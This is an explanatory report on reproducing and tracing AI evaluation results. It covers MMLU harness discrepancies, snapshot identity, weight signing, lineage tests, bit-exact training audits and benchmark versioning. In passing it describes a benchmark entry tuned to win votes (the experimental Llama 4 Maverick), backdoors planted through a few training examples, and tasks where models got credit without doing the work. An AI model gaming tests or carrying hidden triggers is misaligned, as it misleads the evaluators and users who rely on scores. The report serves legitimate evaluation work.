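# Reproducing and tracing AI evaluation results, models and red-team findings across organisations

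## What it means to reproduce an AI evaluation result

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI model, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outside testers, government institutes and auditors produce their own. Buyers, regulators and researchers rely on scores from tests they did not see. Reproducing a result means having a second party check whether it holds. That party may recalculate the score from stored records, rerun the test, or test the same claim in a different way. These checks need different materials and support different conclusions.

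### Two scores for LLaMA 65B

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA 65B, a language model with 65 billion parameters. Two scores for it on the same test circulated that year, 63.7 and 48.8 per cent.

The test was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 fields. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25 per cent. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced the model, gives a score of 63.4. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the same model stood far lower. After users questioned the gap, the company's staff took three publicly available programs for administering MMLU and ran them on one set of models. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results, here in per cent for five of the models:

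| Model | Original code (UC Berkeley) | HELM (Stanford) | EleutherAI harness, used by the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The choice of program changed the order of the models as well as the scores. Falcon-40B led LLaMA 65B by about four points under the EleutherAI program and trailed it by seven or eight under the other two. Nor was the EleutherAI program simply a harder marker, since GPT-NeoX-20B gained some seven points from it. (The article at one point calls 63.7 the published score. The paper's own figure is 63.4, and 63.7 came from HELM.)

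All three programs use the same questions and put five solved examples before each one. They differ slightly in the prompt, the text the model receives. HELM and the EleutherAI program write "Question:" before the question. The EleutherAI program also writes "Choices:" before the options and leaves out the opening line that names the subject.

The three implementations differ more in how they decide what the model answered. A language model computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. The original code compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the answer. HELM has the model produce text and checks whether that text is the right letter. The January 2023 version of the EleutherAI program added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each complete answer, including both the letter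 and the wording, and took the answer with the highest total.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right answer is A, and the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.30, the letter B 0.20, an irrelevant word 0.35, and C and D much less. The original code marks the model right because A is the most probable of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong because the irrelevant word is more probable than any of them. Suppose also that, once the letter is in place, the model gives the wording of answer A a probability of 0.01 and the shorter wording of B 0.05. Multiplying the letter and wording probabilities gives 0.003 for A and 0.010 for B, so the EleutherAI program takes B as the model's answer and also marks it wrong.

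Users in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* offered another explanation, that the EleutherAI program split text into tokens incorrectly and so put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. It is unclear from the two accounts how much of the fifteen points each cause explains. Contributors to the program then changed its MMLU scoring to match the original code, and Hugging Face updated the leaderboard.

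### The parts of an evaluation

The model is the system under test, and the task is the question or problem it has to solve. The harness is the software that builds the prompts, calls the model, operates any tools, and applies retries and limits during a test. The scorer is the program, person or second model that turns outputs into scores. A run is one execution of an evaluation on one model with fixed settings. The log is the stored record of a run's inputs, outputs, tool calls, scores and settings, and the item-level record is the part of the log that gives the result for each task. Other organisations use some of these words differently, and many people say "benchmark" for what this report calls an "evaluation".

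Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model *m* as a chain of functions:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

An evaluation result depends on the model *m*, the dataset D and four other components. P is the rule that turns the dataset into prompts. I is inference, the procedure by which the model generates its answers, including the limit on their length and the signals that end them. E extracts an answer from the output and scores it, and A combines the scores into a total. Two parties who report the same model and dataset may still differ in any of the other four.

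An evaluation can score either the probabilities of the possible answers or the text that the model generates. The original code for MMLU and HELM differ in this choice, yet their scores for LLaMA 65B were within 0.1 points of each other. The same choice was one of those tested in an audit of ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. There it moved the scores of eight models, by a median of 2.8 percentage points and at most by 40.9. A reader therefore cannot apply a standard correction to make two such scores comparable. Running all the audited benchmarks through one harness with uniform settings moved nine of the ten models by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

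### Recomputation, re-run and replication

The word "reproduce" covers three checks of increasing scope.

| Check | What the second party does | What it must hold | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Derives the reported score again from the stored logs | The logs and the scoring rule | The reported number follows from the recorded outputs |
| Re-run | Executes the same evaluation again on the same model with the same settings | The model, the test and the settings | The procedure gives the same result again, within chance variation |
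| Replication | Tests the same claim with a newly built evaluation or setup | Only the claim, and some way to query the model it concerns | The claim does not depend on one way of testing it |

Recomputation means scoring the original outputs again. It takes the fewest resources of the ways to reproduce a result, because nobody has to query the tested model. Since the outputs are fixed, any change in the score comes from the scoring. If the scorer is an ordinary program, the new score should match the original exactly.

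If the scorer is itself a language model, it is unreasonable to expect an exact match. *ListQA* (2026), which introduces a test of factual knowledge in list form, reports five re-scorings of the answers of three models, with one judge model at a setting that allows some randomness. Each model's total varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 86 to 90 per cent of the 9,045 answers received the same score all five times. Small differences on single items cancelled out in the total, so anyone relying on item-level scores needs more caution than someone using only the total. Replacing the judge can change results more. *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental-health benchmarks, found nearly identical results with the original judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, but substantial shifts on nearly all measures when newer models judged the same systems with the same data and prompts.

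Recomputing a score from saved outputs carries over any error made when those outputs were generated. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared HELM's released records for three older open models with new local runs on fourteen benchmarks. For one reasoning test, HELM's record of the model Pythia-6.9B contained empty answers and scores of zero. Anyone who recomputed the score from that record would get zero again. Lower-level files showed that the model had produced text, but every answer began with a line break, which the harness treated as a stop signal, so it discarded the rest. The local run used different serving software and produced non-empty answers, with low scores above zero.

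A re-run can expose faults of that kind, but its score also depends partly on chance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one unchanged configuration of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use with 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. They varied partly because the model took different steps each time and partly because the scorer wrote new grading criteria for each task on every run. On such a test, a developer could report 75 per cent and an outsider obtain 60 without either having made a mistake. A single re-run is therefore weak evidence for or against the original result, whether it agrees or disagrees.

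Replication requires the least from the original party and is the hardest to interpret when it fails. The leaderboard's LLaMA score was a replication, since it tested the same claim with the same questions but used a different prompt and scoring rule. Many readers mistook it for a failed re-run. Hugging Face describes how someone could retrain LLaMA 65B perfectly, score 48.8 and wrongly conclude that the training had failed. Batzner and colleagues, who maintain a shared database of evaluation results, treat both scores as valid records, each labelled with its harness.

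Separately built tests of a similar skill can also disagree for mundane reasons. Berriche and colleagues compared how closely related tasks from different cybersecurity benchmarks ranked the ten models, using two pairs of tasks. On Kendall's tau-b, a measure that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.24. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to scoring conventions, such as whether a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

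### Who takes part, and what each party keeps private

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. Its evaluations of its own model are first-party, and those by an outside organisation are third-party. Developers usually guard their most valuable models, their training methods and anything about unreleased products.

Third-party evaluators also keep test material private, because a model that has seen the questions during training scores higher than it would on unseen ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. SecBench, one of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, reports 47,910 questions, of which 3,000 are public.

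Government institutes also test models, often for dangerous uses such as cyberattacks or weapons, where the test questions and good answers can themselves do harm. The International Network, formed in November 2024, has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. An auditor checks a developer's claims or procedures against a standard and normally owes its client confidentiality. The reader of the report may be a regulator, a researcher or a company choosing a model. Such a company may not want to reveal how it plans to use the model, and it usually has only the published text, which often omits the settings needed to re-run the test.

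These interests conflict with what a second party needs to reproduce a result. Logs contain the test questions, so an evaluator that releases its logs for recomputation also reveals its test. A re-run requires either the developer to provide access to the model or the evaluator to hand over the test.

### Weights, endpoints, snapshot identifiers and hashes

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a checkpoint is one saved copy of them. An organisation that has the weights can run the model on its own machines and keep it unchanged indefinitely. Many developers do not release their weights, so testers send prompts to an endpoint, a network address through which a provider lets others use a model it runs.

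An endpoint gives evaluators less control over the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because some accept less text at once or store the weights at lower numerical precision. A provider can also change or withdraw the service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) found that four of eight endpoints disappeared within ten weeks of the measurements.

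A snapshot identifier is a provider's name for one fixed version of a model, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" or "claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219", where the date is part of the name. "GPT-4o" alone is a product name, which the provider may later use for a newer version. Even with a dated identifier, a tester using the model remotely cannot see which weights produced the answer.

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. If one character of the file changes, so does the hash, so two parties can check whether they hold the same file by comparing hashes, without sending each other the file. Programmers also use hashes to identify an exact version of a program's code, and Hugging Face published such hashes for the EleutherAI and HELM code in its MMLU comparison.

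Matching names and numbering don't guarantee that two evaluation runs used the same items. On a product-matching test, HELM's official record and the local run by Batzner and colleagues each contained 1,000 items, numbered identically and drawn by the same procedure with the same random seed. Yet when the researchers compared hashes of each item's text and correct answer, none of the 1,000 matched. A newer version of a data-handling library had put the rows of the source table in a different order, so the same procedure picked different product pairs. Comparing the runs by item number would have paired answers to unrelated questions.

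### Reproducibility and validity

Reproducibility, whether repeating an evaluation gives the same result, is different from validity, whether the evaluation measures what its users take it to measure. The International Network's guidance distinguishes construct validity (whether a test captures the concept it names) from external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to real use). It also notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists internal validity, external validity and reproducibility as separate requirements for model evaluations. These requirements are in the code's Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models.

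A wrong answer key is the simplest way to get a stable false result. If 50 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95 per cent in the first run, in every re-run and in every recomputation. Only someone who inspects the items, or builds a new test with an independent key, will notice. To find such errors, Berriche and colleagues used disagreement between the models and the key to flag suspicious questions. An automated checker with access to search examined 998 of them, confirming 238 as errors in the key and clearing 653. Because these questions were chosen as suspicious, the results don't give an error rate for the benchmarks as a whole.

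The harness can cause the same problem. One benchmark in that audit stopped the model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it hit a line break early and returned nothing. Repeating the test with those settings would repeat the failure. Removing the stop signal, allowing enough length and stripping out the reasoning raised the score by 85.9 points, so the original score was almost no evidence of what the model knew about cybersecurity.

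Consistent answers from a model are not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Sarkar had eight models repeatedly extract the structure of the same prompts and compared the results with a known correct version. The most consistent models were not reliably the most accurate. The study is small, with 22 prompts in its main panel and as few as three for one model, so it serves as a warning but cannot establish how often consistency and accuracy diverge.

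Explaining the discrepancy in MMLU scores left the question of validity open. Each of the three programs could give a repeatable score, but someone still had to decide which score represented the model's knowledge. Hugging Face's article does not settle this. Looking only at the four answer letters gets the most out of a model, but it also rules out every other response, which may make weak models look better than they are. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models do not always provide.

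## Establishing which model was tested and where it came from

A score describes a running system, and the model is only one part of it. Anyone else who wants to re-run the test or apply its result to a product needs to know every part that can change the answers.

| Item | What the tester should record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshot identifier of a hosted model, or hashes of downloaded weights | A product name can point to new weights later |
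| Provider | The company that ran the model, and its endpoint | Hosts of the same weights use different software and limits |
| Numerical precision | The number format of the weights, such as 16-bit or 8-bit | Coarser numbers can change the outputs |
| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions that precede the user's message | A consumer app and an endpoint may use different instructions |
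| Reasoning setting | Whether the model writes out its reasoning first, and at what length | The model may run out of room before it answers |
| Sampling | Temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of each token | At higher temperatures, answers vary more between runs |
| Tools | Search, code execution and the like, with their versions | A tool may supply an answer that the model lacks |
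| Safeguards | Filters on inputs and outputs, and whether they were on | A filter can block an answer that the model gave |

Safeguards matter especially in tests for dangerous abilities. If a system does not answer a question about making a weapon, the score alone does not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer.

A product name does not specify any of these items. When Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, several companies began to offer access to them. *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, by the programmer Simon Willison, lists how much text each host accepted. For Maverick, Fireworks accepted up to 1.05 million tokens and Together 524,000. Meta advertised a limit of 10 million tokens for Scout, but Groq and Fireworks accepted 128,000 and Together 328,000. A test using a 600,000-token document would therefore run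 on Maverick at Fireworks and fail at Together, yet testers using either host could truthfully report that they had used Llama 4 Maverick.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

The same release produced a well-known case in which the tested model differed from the released one. Chatbot Arena, a site run by LMArena, asks people to vote for the better of two models' answers and turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Meta's announcement, as Willison quotes it, described "an experimental chat version" of Maverick "scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that this score put Maverick in second place.

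The model on LMArena was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and its weights differed from those Meta had released for download. After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, which suggested that Meta had tuned it to win votes. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

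Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls this reply somewhat evasive. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions.

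LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, heise online points out, and Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. But readers were not told that the result did not apply to the model they could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that this was a custom model optimised for human preference. LMArena also changed its leaderboard rules.

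The identifiers were public throughout, so a reader could have found the mismatch by comparing the name on the leaderboard with the name on the download page. Anyone who relies on a launch score can make the same comparison, but it fails when a developer gives only the product name or uses the same name for two variants.

### Three levels of snapshot identity

A hosted model may give different answers to the same question even when the tester uses the correct identifier. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) proposes that every evaluation report state, on a three-level scale, how firmly the tester could identify the model.

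| Level | What identifies the model | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model name only | How the endpoint behaved during that session |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment identifier that the provider keeps fixed | The weights stayed the same, but the outputs may still vary |
| L2 | A hash of weights on the tester's own machines, with fixed hardware and software and batch-invariant kernels | Much steadier outputs on a quiet server, which the tester still has to verify |

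Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a graphics processor. A provider usually processes many customers' requests together in a batch. With ordinary kernels, the batch size can change how numbers are rounded, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which token the model outputs. Batch-invariant kernels are meant to give the same result whatever the batch size.

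The scale came out of a failed study by Zhu and Zhang, who wanted to find out whether one language model, the observer, could judge from part of a solution whether another model would reach the right answer. They preregistered the study, fixing the procedure and the pass marks before collecting data. The observer first had to pass tests of its own steadiness, and it failed them in both campaigns.

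In the first campaign, a model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The observer read each solution up to a certain point and gave the probability that its final answer was correct. For a tenth of the problems, the researchers repeated the measurement in the same session and compared the observer's two rankings of the four solutions using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. The median correlation had to reach 0.90 to pass, but it was 0.400.

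This failure came largely from the design of the tasks. The probabilities were steady, with a median change of 0.007 against a permitted 0.03. But in about 84 per cent of the tasks the four solutions were all correct or all wrong, so the observer gave them nearly equal probabilities. The smallest gap between the probabilities of two neighbouring solutions had a median of 3 in ten billion, so even a tiny change could reorder them.

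The second campaign is more relevant to hosted models. The observer now had to rank ten solutions in a single answer. The researchers sent 100 such requests, then sent byte-identical copies at least 24 hours later. They required 99 per cent of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78 of 100 did. The information the provider returned with the answers had not changed. How much this matters depends on how the rankings are used. The top-ranked solution was the same in 95 of the 100 pairs, and 98.6 per cent of all pairwise orderings agreed.

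To check whether the provider had changed something overnight, Zhu and Zhang replayed the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Two rounds from the same day agreed on a median of 80.5 per cent of the rankings, compared with 80.0 per cent for two rounds from different days. A repetition over five further days gave 81.5 and 81.0 per cent. The rankings already varied within a single afternoon, and waiting a day added no measurable variation.

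Models from several companies gave inconsistent rankings when sent the same requests on the same day. Median agreement was 87.9 per cent for DeepSeek's model, 85.0 for OpenAI's, 77.5 for Alibaba's Qwen and 74.0 for Mistral's. These figures measure consistency and do not show which model ranks best. Some providers return a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that served the request, but it did not help explain the differences. Mistral and Qwen left the field empty. OpenAI returned 19 different codes in one day, and answers with the same code agreed slightly less often than answers with different codes. DeepSeek always returned the same code, which named the build, the precision and the date, yet about 12 per cent of its rankings still differed.

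For L2, the researchers ran an open model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels. When the server was otherwise idle, 98.7 per cent of the well-formed rankings agreed. With eight other streams of requests running, agreement fell to 89.3 per cent. If malformed rankings count as disagreements, the figures are 92.8 and 83.0 per cent. Heavy traffic can therefore produce as much variation as the commercial endpoints showed, although the experiment cannot establish that traffic is the cause there. The experiment covered one model on one software setup, and the researchers did not record the graphics driver version.

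A ranking of ten near-equal solutions is unusually sensitive to small changes, because swapping two neighbours makes the whole answer count as different. A total score over hundreds of questions should vary much less, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to how much an ordinary benchmark score will vary. They do show that an unchanged model name, or even an unchanged fingerprint, is not evidence that the outputs are unchanged.

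The boundary between L0 and L1 is also less clear than it appears in the table. Zhu and Zhang class their own campaigns as L0, even though they sent their requests to a model with a date in its name. The difference seems to be what the provider promises about the identifier. In the documentation they cite for L1, Anthropic promises fixed weights for a given identifier but warns of "minor differences in observable behavior" as the serving infrastructure changes.

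Testers can make several checks at any level. The endpoint usually returns a model name with each answer, which is worth storing every time because it can be more exact than the name in the request. OpenAI's endpoint, for instance, answered requests for "gpt-4.1" with "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14". Settings need checking too. Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which an endpoint did not treat a setting as its documentation described, including a limit on output length that one model exceeded 39-fold. One provider refused a temperature of 0 and accepted only 0.6. Testers can also compare samples of a model's answers over time, using statistics to look for changes in the model.

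### Hashing and signing weights

An organisation that receives a model as files can identify it much more precisely than one that uses it through an endpoint. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The sender computes a hash of every file that affects the model's behaviour. Besides the weights, which often fill many files, these include the configuration, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and the template that arranges a conversation into a prompt.
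2. The sender puts the file names and hashes into one list, called a manifest.
3. The sender signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the sender holds. The signature is a short string computed from the key and the manifest.
4. The receiver computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the sender's public key, which anyone may have.

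The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, promotes model signing of this kind so that developers do not each invent their own scheme. The weakest step is usually delivering the public key. An attacker who can replace the model on a download page may also be able to replace the key beside it, so the receiver should obtain the key by a separate route.

A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since someone with the private key signed them. It does not prove that the signer trained the model, or that the training data were what the signer claims. Anyone who steals the key can produce valid signatures, and a developer can sign a model that contains a hidden flaw. The signature also does not connect a model to a score. Meta could have validly signed both versions of Maverick, but the signatures would have helped only if the leaderboard had published the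 hash of the version it tested, so that readers could compare it with the hash of the download.

Testers should hash the files that the test machine actually loads and store the hashes with the results. Many testers convert a model to lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware. The converted files have new hashes, which can't be matched to the developer's manifest. These testers should keep the hashes of both versions and the exact conversion command, so that someone else can repeat the conversion from the signed original. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash, so a mismatch does not prove that two models behave differently.

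None of this works for a model that is available only through an endpoint. Attestation, in which the provider's hardware signs a statement about the files it has loaded, can partly solve this problem.

### Bills of materials and documentation fields

A hash shows that two files are the same, but not how the model was made. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model or product: the base model, the datasets, the software libraries, and the version, licence and hash of each. The idea comes from software security, where companies use such lists to find every product that contains a faulty library. If red-teamers found a hidden trigger phrase in an open base model, a company with forty AI products could search its bills of materials for that model's hash and first test the products that contain it.

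The bill is still a declaration by the supplier. If the supplier leaves out a dataset, the bill looks complete anyway, and a signature proves only who made the declaration. Entries with a hash are easier to verify, if the receiver can obtain the component.

For documentation that people read, the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft in July 2026 under the number AI 300-1. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, set out templates for describing datasets and models. The model template has eight main fields and requires only one of them, "identifying descriptors". This field must contain enough information for a reader to determine whether a given model is the one described. A more detailed default profile divides the main fields into smaller ones. Those that bear on identity and testing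 have the following status:

| Field in the default model profile | Status |
|---|---|
| Brief description of the model | Required |
| Version identifier of the document itself | Required |
| Version identifier and release date of the model | Recommended if outsiders can access the model |
| Policy on versions and updates | Recommended |
| Evaluation methods, metrics and results | Recommended |
| Cryptographic signature of the model | Optional |
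| Lineage: earlier models from which this one derives, and how | Optional |
| Third-party evaluation, including what access the testers had | Optional |
| Stability and reproducibility of evaluation results | Optional |
| List of changes since deployment | Optional |

A developer could therefore follow the template without publishing a signature or the name of the base model. The draft also labels version information as a whole "conditionally required", but the cross-references that should give the condition point to the download address and to a field that does not exist. This looks like a numbering error, and it makes it unclear when a version number is required.

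Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, which is narrower than a tester needs because it excludes the filters that providers put around the model. They leave whole systems to future work because they consider documentation practice for them less mature. A conforming document can therefore fully identify the weights but omit the system prompt, tools and safeguards of the system that produced a score.

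The templates are voluntary, but the draft lets anyone write an alternative profile with stricter rules, so a buyer or regulator could make signatures and lineage mandatory in its own profile. Comments on the draft were due by 16 September 2026, and NIST plans to pass the final version to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

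If nobody has declared a model's lineage, or the declaration is in doubt, an outsider can look for similarities to other models. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The new model may inherit the original's flaws, so evaluators who have already tested the original would want to know that the two are related.

Comparing two models is fairly direct when both sets of weights are available. Models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights in corresponding positions, while light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values. The comparison is harder if someone has rearranged the weights or changed the size of the model.

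A tester who can see only the models' outputs sends the same prompts to the suspected descendant and its possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. Any two competent models agree on many prompts, so the tester also needs a baseline from models known to be unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest of ten unrelated models on 480. The difference of 140 prompts is more than six times its standard error of about 22, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

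Two models that learned from the same third model's answers, or from much the same data, can resemble each other without either descending from the other. A test that counts matches between two models gives the same result in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. Extensive further training can also weaken the resemblance enough for the test to miss a true descendant.

The error rates of such a test mean little unless we know what share of the models tested are true descendants. A hypothetical test might detect 90 per cent of descendants and wrongly flag 2 per cent of unrelated models. On a benchmark of 1,000 models, half of them descendants, it would flag 450 correctly and 10 wrongly, so 98 per cent of its positive results would be correct. If someone used it to search 1,000 models on a public site, of which 20 were descendants, it would flag 18 correctly and about 20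 wrongly, so more than half of its positive results would be false. A positive result from a broad search is therefore a reason to investigate further. The same result deserves much more weight in a dispute about one particular pair of models where other evidence already points to descent.

### Repeating the training itself

The most demanding check of a model's origin is to retrain it from the published data and recipe and see whether the weights match. They normally do not, even if everyone is honest, because of how computers round numbers.

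Models store most of their numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds up to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units and combines the parts in an order that depends on the chip, while an ordinary processor may add from one end to the other. Each of the many thousands of training steps starts from the rounded results of the last, so small differences accumulate. A second party that repeats the training and gets slightly different weights cannot tell whether the cause is rounding or the developer's use of undisclosed data.

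Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model whose training, they claim, anyone can repeat exactly, to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. They work for Gensyn, the company that built it. Many machine-learning programs already have a "deterministic mode", but this ensures identical results only on the same machine. Gensyn's library, RepOps, performs every sum in one fixed order on all supported hardware. It also removes three other sources of difference:

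- Some chips compute a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. RepOps always rounds twice.
- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, and other processors by default do not. RepOps sets such numbers to zero everywhere.
- Different platforms draw different random numbers from the same starting seed. RepOps computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

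The order of the training text must not depend on the number of machines either, so Gensyn defined one fixed sequence of text and then assigned pieces of it to the GPUs. It also fixed the order in which the machines combine their results.

To audit a training step, a person loads the published state of the model and rebuilds the text for that step from the seed. One computer then repeats in sequence the work that the cluster's GPUs did in parallel. It combines the results in the same order as the cluster, updates the weights and compares the outcome with the published record. Gensyn released the data, the training code, a hash for each step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. To check a step between two checkpoints, an auditor would presumably have to replay the steps leading up to it.

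The model has 1.61 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, in 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of computing. Repeating the run on one of these GPUs would take about three and a half years at the same speed. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each verify a few steps, together covering the whole run.

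An auditor has to replay nearly all of the training steps because, as the report notes, a developer can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) with only a few pieces of training data. If the tampering affected a single step, an auditor who replayed 100 steps at random would have about a 0.12 per cent chance of picking it. Older methods, such as "proof-of-learning", need less computation but give only probable answers, and Donaghy and colleagues argue that they could miss a backdoor for the same reason.

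Exact repetition also slows training. On the full cluster, Gensyn's software processed about 217,000 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for a standard PyTorch version of the same model, so the report describes it as roughly five times slower. That comparison leaves out the hash computed at every step, which the released run included and the audit needs. With hashing, Gensyn's software processed 169,000 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Gensyn also trained with 8-bit arithmetic to save time, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit. With 16-bit arithmetic on both sides and no hashing, Gensyn's software was 8.8 times slower.

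Because of the cost, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth of the text used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. A frontier model developer would have to accept a similar slowdown on a far more expensive training run and show auditors its data and code.

The main evidence that the method works comes from Gensyn itself, which restarted the run several times after engineering problems and used the hashes to check that repeated steps gave the same results. Outsiders can test the claim on their own hardware, though using RepOps, which the report describes as proprietary. A separately written program that reached the same hashes would be stronger evidence.

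A complete audit would establish that the declared data and code produced the published weights, but not that the data are free of bias or errors. A backdoor in the declared data would pass every check, although auditors would at least have the data and could search it for backdoors.

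## Versioning the tasks, the harness and the scorer

The same benchmark name can refer to different tests, just as the same product name can refer to different models. The benchmark's owner may correct, add or remove tasks without changing the name, and each tester chooses a harness, a scorer and a limit on how long the model may work. A result therefore needs to be reported with the versions of its tasks, harness and scorer, and of its statistical method if it is more than a simple percentage.

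Testers easily overlook the limit on how many tokens a model can use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attack a simulated computer network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. Two testers could run the same tasks with the same code and still get very different scores if one allowed ten times as many tokens.

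Whether to keep the harness fixed depends on the purpose of the evaluation. OpenAI recommends a shared setup for comparing models, but the strongest credible setup for finding out what one model can do. For example, its GPT-5.5 does better on long cyber tasks when the harness condenses earlier steps to keep the relevant information available, so a harness without that feature would understate the model's ability. An evaluator who wants to support both kinds of claim can report two scores, each with its own harness version.

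### Semantic versioning

Programmers often use semantic versioning, which labels each release with three numbers, such as 1.0.0. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a consistent scheme of this kind for evaluations. The first number (major) changes when the evaluators make a significant change to the design, the second (minor) when they add or adjust something, and the third (patch) when they fix a bug.

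Older models need new runs if a change, major or minor, affects what a model receives or can do during the test. If the change affects only how people judge or count the outputs, the stored records are enough. The table applies both distinctions to common changes, though evaluators may reasonably draw the line between major and minor differently.

| Change | Usual level | What older models need |
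|---|---|---|
| Correct an answer key or a bug in the scorer | Patch | New scores for the stored outputs |
| Correct an error in the statistical analysis | Patch | A new calculation from the stored item scores |
| Remove faulty tasks | Minor | New totals from the stored item scores |
| Add tasks | Minor | Runs on the added tasks |
| Reword a task or supply a missing file | Minor | Runs on the changed tasks |
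| Replace the harness or raise its limits | Major, unless a comparison shows little effect | Runs on all tasks, or a sample of models run under both versions |
| Measure a different ability | Major | A new series, separate from the old scores |

The version number is also a poor guide to how far the scores moved. Correcting one line in a scorer is a patch, but it can change a result more than adding fifty tasks. With each version, the owner should publish a list of the tasks that changed and the scores of some models under both versions. The owner should also keep the old version available so others can still check results that cite it.

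### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Its best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

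In January 2026 METR changed both the tasks and the harness from its first version, as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the set from 170 to 228. It also updated 53 others, changing the definition of 27, the estimated human working time for 13, and both for another 13. It generally removed or modified tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring function had errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

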